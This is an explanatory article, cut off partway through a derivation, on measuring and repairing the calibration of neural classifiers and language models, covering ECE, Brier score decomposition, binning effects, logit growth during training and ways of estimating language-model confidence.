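# Calibration of neural classifiers and language models, and its repair with Venn-ABERS and conformal prediction

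## What calibration means and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers also give each input a number between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if these numbers match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of the cases to which it gives probability 0.8, about 80% should turn out as predicted.

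Calibration matters when someone acts on a predicted probability. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter of the early 2000s, gives every message a score from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam) and has two adjustable cutoffs. A December 2002 message on the project's mailing list, with the subject *an alternative use of filters*, explains that mail below the lower cutoff counts as legitimate, mail above the upper one as spam, and anything between as "unsure". The default cutoffs were 0.20 and 0.90. Suppose a user assigns a loss of 1 to checking an unsure message, 5 to finding spam in the inbox, and 10 to having a legitimate message filed as spam. If a message is spam with probability $p$, the expected loss is $10(1-p)$ for filing it as spam, $5p$ for delivering it, and 1 for checking it. Filing has the lowest expected loss when $p$ exceeds 0.9, and delivering has the lowest when $p$ is below 0.2, so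 the default cutoffs minimize this user's expected loss if the scores are calibrated.

The cutoffs are right only if the score matches the actual frequency of spam. SpamBayes computes its score from two statistical tests, which don't guarantee that 90% of messages scoring 0.9 are spam. If only 80% of the messages that score 0.95 are spam, filing them leads to an average loss of 2 units each, twice the loss from checking them. The filter may still rank messages very well from least to most suspicious, even though its cutoffs are in the wrong place.

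### Logits and softmax

A neural classifier first computes one raw number per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into values that are positive and sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A language model applies softmax over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words) each time it produces the next one.

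Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula does not tie them to how often anything happens. Doubling three logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top value from 0.67 to 0.87. At most one of those values can match how often the top class is correct. It is therefore safer to treat a logit or softmax output as a score until someone has compared it with outcomes.

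### Calibration of one answer and of every class

Let $Y$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $P$ be the probability that the predictor gave it. The predictor is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid P) = P,$$

that is, if among all cases with the same stated probability the event happens at just that rate. This is a statement about groups of cases. It does not require the predictor to know the chance of the event in each single case, and a very lazy predictor can satisfy it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of an image collection that is half dogs and half cats: a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated and of little use to anyone.

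For classifiers with more than two classes, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, check only the class that the network ranks first. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for that class and $\hat{P}$ for its probability, they require $\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$. A stricter requirement applies the same test to each class separately. Kumar and colleagues motivate it with a diagnosis of 50% benign tumour, 10% aggressive cancer and 40% something else, where the patient has good reason to care about the 10%.

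A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a two-class model always gives its top class 0.8, picks A and B equally often, and is right 90% of the time when it picks A and 70% of the time when it picks B. Its top answers are right 80% of the time overall, which matches its stated confidence, but the 0.8 should be 0.9 when it picks A and 0.7 when it picks B.

Work on language models mostly uses the top-answer version, in which $Y$ records whether the model's answer was right and $P$ is its confidence in that answer. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right. For example, suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a probability of 0.99, and 80 of them are right. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.6, and 50 are right. The model is overconfident by 0.19 in the first group and by 0.10 in the second.

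### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated predictor lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the practice to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920. The 200 answers give two points, (0.99, 0.80) and (0.6, 0.5). Most classifiers, however, output a different number for nearly every input, so there are no groups in which to count frequencies. The usual remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and plot one point per bin. The plot doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far off the diagonal may represent half the data or only three examples. A histogram of the stated probabilities, placed under the plot, shows these counts.

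Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ cases in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of answers in the bin that were right and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average stated probability. For the 200 answers this is $\tfrac12 \times 0.19 + \tfrac12 \times 0.10 = 0.145$.

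Measuring calibration requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each question, which most benchmarks could supply, but few developers report it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

We could easily bring the ECE of the 200 answers down to zero in two ways. We could replace 0.99 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.5, which are the observed rates, or we could give every answer a confidence of 0.65, since 130 of the 200 were right. Only the first method keeps the information that one group of answers is more reliable than the other, but both get the same ECE. In a real comparison, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), a constant predictor ranked first on an ECE-type measure.

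### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The original 200 answers score 0.228. Stating 0.8 and 0.5 brings this down to 0.205, whereas stating 0.65 throughout gives 0.2275, hardly any improvement. So the Brier score does separate the two repairs, and a little algebra shows how. Take a group of cases that share the stated probability $p_j$ and in which a fraction $o_j$ of the outcomes are 1. The mean squared error within the group is

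$$(p_j - o_j)^2 + o_j(1 - o_j).$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap, which correcting the stated values removes. The second does not depend on $p_j$, so changing the group's stated value cannot reduce it. For the 200 answers, the first terms average $\tfrac12(0.19^2 + 0.10^2) = 0.023$ and the second terms average $\tfrac12(0.16 + 0.25) = 0.205$.

That remainder splits again. Let $w_j$ be the share of cases in group $j$ and $\bar{o}$ the overall rate, here 0.65. Then

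$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_j w_j (p_j - o_j)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_j w_j (o_j - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The score is $0.02305 - 0.0225 + 0.2275 = 0.22805$. The model's ability to separate good answers from doubtful ones lowers the score by 0.0225, but its overconfidence raises it by 0.02305. The model therefore does slightly worse than always predicting the base rate, which would score 0.2275.

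Professional forecasts can fail in the same way. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, scored rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger over 86 days. The ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which they describe as world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast at the observed frequency of rain would have had. Discrimination lowered the system's score by 0.044, but miscalibration raised it by 0.066. A purely statistical forecast scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017.

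The three-part split is exact when the predictor uses a limited set of values, but only approximate when continuous forecasts are binned. Dimitriadis and colleagues make it exact again by choosing the groups with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function from stated probabilities to outcomes. This also ensures that neither the miscalibration term nor the discrimination term is negative.

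Sharpness is the name for how far predictions differ from case to case instead of staying near the overall average. One can measure it by the variance of the stated probabilities: 0.038 for the original answers, 0.0225 after correction and 0 for the constant. The original model is the sharpest of the three, but some of that sharpness is bluff. Once a predictor is calibrated, its variance equals its discrimination term, and more sharpness is then a plain gain. (Usage varies here. Kumar and colleagues put the word "sharpness" on the whole part of the squared error that is left after calibration.)

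The uncertainty term of the Brier score is the same for all forecasters predicting the same rain, but when $Y$ records whether a model's own answer was right, the term changes with the model's accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models four-option questions and used as a baseline a random guess stated with confidence 0.25, which scores $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. Five models did worse, but this does not by itself prove they are miscalibrated. A model that is right half the time and always states 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, which is also worse than the baseline.

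### Log loss and AUROC

Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\mathrm{LL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \bigr]$$

Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. In the example, the 20 wrong answers assigned a confidence of 0.99 account for more than half of the total log loss. If the model had assigned a confidence of 1 instead of 0.99, the Brier score would have risen from 0.228 to 0.230, while the log loss would have become infinite.

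Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, this follows from the formula for a single group, $(p - o)^2 + o(1-o)$, which is smallest at $p = o$. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Under the mean absolute difference $|p - y|$, a forecaster who knows that an event has probability 0.8 gets the best expected score by stating 1.

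AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

The 130 right and 70 wrong answers form 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 4,000 pairs and the two tie in 4,100. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.665. Replacing 0.99 and 0.6 with 0.8 and 0.5 keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. The constant ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

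| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.228 | 0.821 | 0.665 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.597 | 0.665 |
| 0.65 throughout | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |

Anyone who reports a low ECE should also report a proper score or a measure of sharpness. Otherwise, the reader cannot rule out the case in the bottom row.

### How bins and sample size change ECE

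The example suited ECE because the stated probabilities took only two values. In general, the binned formula estimates the quantity of interest, $\mathbb{E}\,|\mathbb{E}(Y \mid P) - P|$, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

Wide bins make it too low, because errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose that 79 of the answers stated at 0.6 had been right. The gaps would then be 0.19 too high in one group and 0.19 too low in the other. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 would show an average confidence of 0.795 and an accuracy of 0.795, for an ECE of zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning a model's outputs can never raise its true calibration error, and that for any choice of bins some data exist on which the binned error is 0 and the real one at least 0.49. They also looked at an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, after correcting its probabilities.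 Fifteen bins suggested an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the real figure was at least twice that. (They used the root mean square of the gaps, and found the same pattern with ECE.)

Narrow bins bias the estimate upward because each holds fewer cases. If every answer has a true 80% chance of being right, the observed fraction will miss 0.8 by about 0.03 on average with 100 answers, and by about 0.10 with 10. ECE adds up absolute values, so these chance misses do not cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated predictor will nearly always show a positive ECE on a finite test set. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a signal-to-noise ratio for calibration tests that scales roughly as $n\epsilon^2/\sqrt{2N}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, $N$ the number of bins and $\epsilon$ the size of the binned miscalibration, so going from 10 bins to 40 halves the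 ratio if $n$ and $\epsilon$ stay the same.

The number of bins should therefore grow with the test set, but slowly. With $m$ bins, $n$ test cases and about the same number of cases in each bin, the variance of the estimated curve is of order $m/n$ and the squared bias is of order $1/m^2$. Balancing the two gives $m$ proportional to $n^{1/3}$, so a test set eight times as large justifies only twice as many bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites the same cube-root rule for the squared version of ECE, and shows that the bias of the binned estimate vanishes only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size.

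The position of the bin boundaries also matters. On one set of Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different reliability diagrams from 9, 10 and 11 bins. Language models that write out their confidence have a similar problem because they favour a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports a relative difference of up to about 13% between the ECE of GPT-5.2 with 10 bins and with 20 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because most of the model's stated values were 90, 95 or 100. With so few values, one can skip the bins and treat each value as its own group, as with the 200 answers.

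### Smoothed versions of ECE

Another defect of ECE, which would remain even with unlimited data, is that a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. Predicting 0.5 for both gives an ECE of 0. Changing the predictions to 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second raises ECE to 0.499, even though both are now slightly closer to the correct labels. For these new predictions, binned ECE is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because both predictions fall into the middle bin and their errors cancel. With an even number, a bin boundary separates them and binned ECE is about 0.5.

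Błasiok and colleagues propose to judge measures against a different standard, the average distance that predictions would have to move to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the two-input example that distance is at most 0.001. The smoothed measure of Błasiok and Nakkiran follows this standard. In place of bins it uses a bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma(t, p_i)$, which is large when the prediction $p_i$ lies close to the point $t$ and fades over a width $\sigma$:

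$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i) \Bigr| \, dt$$

A small change in a prediction now changes the result only slightly, because there are no bin edges to cross. The method also sets $\sigma$ from the data, in proportion to the measured error, so the user has nothing to tune. If the result is $\varepsilon$, some adjustment of at most $\varepsilon$ on average would make the predictions perfectly calibrated.

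Smoothing still lets nearby errors of opposite sign cancel. This is deliberate, so that a predictor very close to a calibrated one counts as nearly calibrated. The constant prediction of 0.65 also still gets a smoothed error of zero. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports this problem in a comparison of two correction methods, which were hard to tell apart from smoothed diagrams alone, and recommends plotting sharpness together with calibration.

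The effect of these jumps on real models is less clear. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared ordinary binned ECE with a smoothed version on pretrained image classifiers and found that they nearly agreed. The two-input example is therefore a worst case, and binned ECE from a large test set is usually informative. But a difference of one percentage point between two models is not informative if it comes from a few hundred questions and one choice of bins.

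### Calibration sets, exchangeable data and marginal guarantees

Replacing 0.99 with 0.8 is an example of post-hoc calibration, which corrects a trained model's scores without changing its weights. The correction is fitted on a calibration set, made up of labelled examples kept out of training. The training data cannot serve this purpose because a large network fits nearly all of its training labels, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new cases.

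The calibration set also cannot serve as the test set. The corrected ECE had to be exactly zero because the same 200 answers supplied both the correction and the score. On 200 new answers of the same kind, chance variation in the two samples would produce an ECE of about 0.05 on average.

"Of the same kind" has a precise meaning. Examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not change when their order does:

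$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. A year of email in order of arrival is generally not exchangeable, because spammers change their methods and December's messages differ from January's. If the $n$ calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to hold any position when all $n+1$ are ranked by score (leaving ties aside). With 99 calibration examples, the chance that the new case has the highest score is exactly 1 in 100, for any model and any distribution. This kind of symmetry is the basis for guarantees that hold for a finite sample without assuming the shape of the data's distribution.

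Such guarantees are usually marginal, meaning they hold on average over calibration sets and test examples, not for each example or group. Suppose a method is guaranteed to be right 90% of the time, and four fifths of the mail is in English. The guarantee holds if the method is right on 95% of the English messages and 70% of the rest. The method can also be right less than 90% of the time for a user whose calibration set happens to be unrepresentative, as long as better results with other calibration sets make up for it. Kumar and colleagues use "marginal calibration" in an unrelated sense, for checking each class separately.

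## Why neural classifiers give extreme probabilities

Many neural classifiers output a probability near 0 or 1 for almost every input, including inputs they classify wrongly. The main cause is the training loss. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits can reduce the loss further.

### How training enlarges the logits

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that lower a loss on labelled examples. For classifiers this loss is usually cross-entropy, also called log loss. It reaches zero only if every correct class gets a probability of exactly 1. Finite logits cannot produce that probability, so there is always some loss left to reduce.

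Suppose a two-class network computes one logit, chooses class 1 when the logit is positive, and classifies every training example correctly, with a logit of 2 or −2. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.127. Rescaling the last layer's weights is enough to double every logit. Every decision stays the same because no logit changes sign, but the probability of the correct class rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.018.

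Errors would stop this growth. Suppose the network gets 10% of new examples wrong, and all its logits on new examples have size $s$. Its average log loss on them is

$$L(s) = 0.9 \log(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{s}),$$

which is lowest at $s = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, where the stated probability is 0.9 and matches the accuracy. Beyond that point, the errors add more loss than the right answers save. Training, however, minimizes the loss on the training examples, and those contain no more errors to hold the logits back.

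| Size of logits | Stated probability | Training loss | Accuracy on new examples | Log loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 90% | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 90% | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 90% | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 90% | 0.800 |

With more classes, what counts is the margin $\Delta_j$ by which the top logit exceeds the logit of each other class $j$. Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term gives the top class a probability of

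$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}},$$

which rises with every margin. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which uses this formula to interpret ECE in image classifiers, cautions that growing margins do not by themselves imply worse calibration. Calibration gets worse only if confidence outruns accuracy on new data.

### Proof and experiments

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that training for too long can make logistic regression, in effect a single-layer network, overconfident. The paper assumes noisy labels, so that no classifier can be right on all new data, and more parameters than training examples, so that some choice of weights fits every training label. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, then makes the weight vector grow without limit while its direction, which determines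 the classifier's decisions, converges. The growing length pushes the stated probabilities toward 0 and 1. In the limit of training, log loss on new data is infinite, and the stated probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones however large the sample. If training stops at the right step, the stated probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. However, that step depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable stopping rule.

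Deep networks behave similarly. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer image network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test error and test log loss both dropped immediately after a planned cut in the step size. Over the rest of training, test error fell from 29% to 27% but log loss rose again, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as it chose classes slightly more accurately.

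This makes it hard to choose when to stop training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the log loss on held-out data into a calibration part and a part that reflects how well the network separates the classes. For an 18-layer network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, the two parts reached their lowest points at different times. The common practice is to keep the version with the lowest total held-out loss, which is therefore a compromise that is best for neither part. They recommend stopping when the classes are best separated and correcting the probabilities afterwards.

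*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE on training and test data throughout a small network's training. With Muon, a recent method of computing weight updates, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. A confidence near 1 is well calibrated on training examples because the network gets nearly all of them right. It is too high only on new examples, and the training loss does not correct this.

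*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) comes closer to a causal test. The part of each update that points along the current weights mainly changes their scale, and the method removes it. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, networks trained this way were as accurate as ordinary ones but less overconfident, and they had a lower test loss.

### Overconfident image networks

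Before neural networks became known for overconfidence, a 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that they typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.165. Two large networks on ImageNet had ECEs of 0.055 and 0.063. Across six image collections and four text collections, most networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 with 15 bins.

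To look for causes, they varied one feature of a network at a time:

- Adding layers, or more filters per layer, raised ECE substantially, even where it reduced classification error.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, raised ECE while slightly improving accuracy.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE. Calibration kept improving as the penalty grew, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

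They did not claim causality, but two of these results are what we would expect from logit growth. A bigger network can fit all its training examples and then keep lowering the loss just by becoming more confident, and weight decay directly opposes the growth of the weights.

ECE was low on two datasets, at 0.004 on photographs of house numbers and 0.009 on Reuters news articles. The networks had error rates of only 2% and 3% on these datasets, and a model's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate because confidence cannot exceed 1. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration.

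### Better-calibrated transformers

The next generation of models seemed to reverse the finding. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their developers pretrained them on large amounts of unlabelled text, and users then fine-tune them on labelled examples for a particular task. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both on three tasks and compared them with two smaller networks that had no pretraining. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four sentences best continues a text. The table gives ECE, calculated with 10 bins and averaged over five runs, on test data of the same kind as the training data.

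| Model | Inference | Paraphrase | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (not pretrained) | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| ESIM (not pretrained) | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| BERT | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| RoBERTa | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.018 |

BERT was wrong 21% of the time on the continuation task and RoBERTa 18%, so both could have been badly overconfident. An easy test, on which models make too few mistakes to be very overconfident, therefore can't explain their low calibration errors. But the smallest model in the table, with 382,000 parameters to BERT's 110 million, was the best calibrated on inference.

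In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best recent models, including Vision Transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, but this effect was smaller than the differences between families. Pretraining on 300 times as many images barely changed calibration in the family they tested. They suspected that architecture matters most, because the two best-calibrated families did not use convolution, the sliding-filter operation in older image networks.

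### Poor calibration in question answering

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, reached the opposite conclusion about transformers that generate text. They computed the probability that a model gives to the wording of each candidate answer, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. UnifiedQA, a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on many question-answering collections, had an ECE of 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice tests, where it was right 77% of the time. On a harder test, where it was right 44% of the time, its ECE was 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When asked what process produces oxygen and sugar, it gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. An eleven-billion-parameter version had lower ECEs, 0.067 and 0.175, so larger size went with better calibration, unlike in the image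 networks of 2017, where it went with worse.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Desai and Durrett's models answered 79% to 91% of their test items correctly, whereas UnifiedQA got more than half of the hard questions wrong and still gave its answers high probabilities. Scoring an answer by its wording also adds noise that a classifier with fixed classes does not have. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94.

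The papers also use different metrics, and accounting for this makes their results conflict more. Desai and Durrett checked only the probability of the chosen class, while Jiang and colleagues included every candidate answer. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 1 and is right 44% of the time. The chosen answers are off by 0.56. The other three options have probability 0 and are each correct about 19% of the time. Averaged over all candidates, ECE is 0.28, half the figure for the chosen answers. UnifiedQA's 0.222 on the hard test may therefore correspond to a gap of around 0.4 by Desai and Durrett's measure.

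The choice of bins can even reverse a trend. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for one family of image models and found a nearly straight line that sloped up or down depending on the number of bins. Small bins bias ECE upward, more so for less accurate models, so using many bins makes accurate models look better calibrated relative to less accurate ones than they really are.

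Fine-tuning matters even when the model and the task stay the same. Giovannotti (*Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn-ABERS Predictors*, 2022) also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect paraphrases in the same collection of questions, and got an ECE of about 0.07, roughly three times Desai and Durrett's. Nearly all of RoBERTa's predictions sat at two extreme values. Both studies used 10 bins, but they divided the data differently, and Desai and Durrett left out some common training settings that they considered brittle. Giovannotti also measured the probability of one fixed class instead of the chosen class, which gives an equal or higher ECE when the bins match.

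Calibration also varies with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, trained BERT-type models three times each and found that the standard deviation of ECE between runs was as high as 0.015. That is more than the difference between BERT and RoBERTa on any task in the table above, so comparing one run of each could easily reverse their order.

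### Underconfident classifiers

Some recent classifiers are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of about 77%. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038.

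A likely reason is that newer training recipes are designed to limit confidence. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with something like 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. In the two-class example, the training loss is then lowest at a logit of 2.2 and rises beyond it. The resulting confidence is calibrated only if accuracy happens to match the target. In Minderer and colleagues' study, the only model family trained with label smoothing was also the only one that was strongly underconfident. When Desai and Durrett applied label smoothing to BERT and RoBERTa, ECE on familiar data rose from about 0.02 to between 0.06 and 0.10.

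Architecture does not reliably predict calibration either. On four collections of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation, contrary to the pattern Minderer and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

The logit-growth mechanism is well established in theory and experiments, but it does not determine how a given classifier will behave. That depends on how long the classifier was trained, how its weights or targets were regularized, and how hard the new examples are. Neither a model's age nor its size predicts even whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. The only way to find out is to measure its calibration on labelled data from the intended use.

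### When people disagree about the label

All these measurements rely on each example having one correct label, but people disagree about the label in many language tasks. Suppose 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 60 say yes. Most datasets would record only "yes". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for many such pairs agrees with the majority every time, so it looks underconfident by 0.4, while a model that gives 1.0 gets a perfect ECE. Yet 0.6 is the chance that a randomly chosen person would say yes. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues on such grounds that calibration to the majority label is the wrong test for these tasks, and proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human judgements on each example.

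Dogah measured how much this matters, using photographs with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100. Dogah corrected each trained model by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, and fitted that constant first to ordinary single labels and then to the share of people who chose each label. The single-label constant always matched the human shares less well, with a Brier score that was worse by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs. On sentence pairs, matching the human shares required dividing the logits by a further factor of 2.2 to 3.5 beyond the single-label constant.

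The gap for language probably overstates the effect of disagreement, because the sentence pairs came from a collection of unusually ambiguous examples, while the single-label constant came from a separate validation set. On one half of the collection, this constant also gave a high ECE against the majority label (0.15 to 0.24), while the constant fitted to human shares gave about 0.05. Some of the gap must therefore come from the difference between the two sets of examples. Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size on the other half, but the largest model there was right only 53% of the time, against 75% for the smallest, so lower accuracy could explain the increase just as well.

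## How well language models know when they are right

A classifier with fixed classes gives each class a probability, and the highest one serves as its confidence. A language model answers in text and can word the same answer in many ways, so it has no single equivalent number. Researchers estimate its confidence from the probabilities of its tokens, from how often repeated samples agree, or from a number the model writes when prompted to state its confidence.

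### Three ways to read confidence

Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If the answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test, this is a single softmax output, as in a classifier. For longer answers, researchers multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "Yes" or "True". All these methods require the model's output probabilities, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues note are often unavailable for leading commercial models.

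One can estimate a model's confidence from its answers alone by measuring how often they agree. One asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the share in the same group as the chosen answer. This multiplies the computation per question and requires a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out, such as "80%". It requires only one ordinary response and works with any model that follows instructions.

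Token probability, agreement across samples and stated confidence can differ because they measure different things. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, would reply "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It is Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2. The most likely reply has a token probability of 0.5, but about 80% of a large number of samples would name Canberra. If someone then asks how sure the model is, it generates new text, which need not say "80%".

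When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities of its answer tokens become a worse guide to whether the answer is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason before answering, then averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its final answers. The model was right 63% of the time, but the average was close to 1, for an ECE of 0.36. The reasoning had usually settled on an answer before the model wrote its final one, so the token probabilities mostly measured how reliably the model copied its conclusion. Measuring agreement across repeated samples avoids this problem because separate runs can reach different conclusions. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time still has an agreement of 1.

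*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on the same models, using academic multiple-choice questions, trivia and school mathematics. It measured agreement over five samples, and self-judgement by the probability the model gave to "Yes" when judging its own answer. The table gives the ECE averaged over the three kinds of question.

| Model | Verbalized confidence | Agreement | Probability of "Yes" |
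|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 0.463 | 0.277 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.452 | 0.443 | 0.357 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.189 | 0.147 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.092 |

The probability of "Yes" had the lowest ECE for three of the four models, but agreement was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones for three of the four. Results differed more between models than between methods.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

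Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, with log loss as the penalty. The result is called a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument that this training pushes a model toward calibration. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let $\hat{p}(A)$ be the total probability that the model gives to the set, and $p(A)$ the share of training text that belongs to it. Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. The loss changes by

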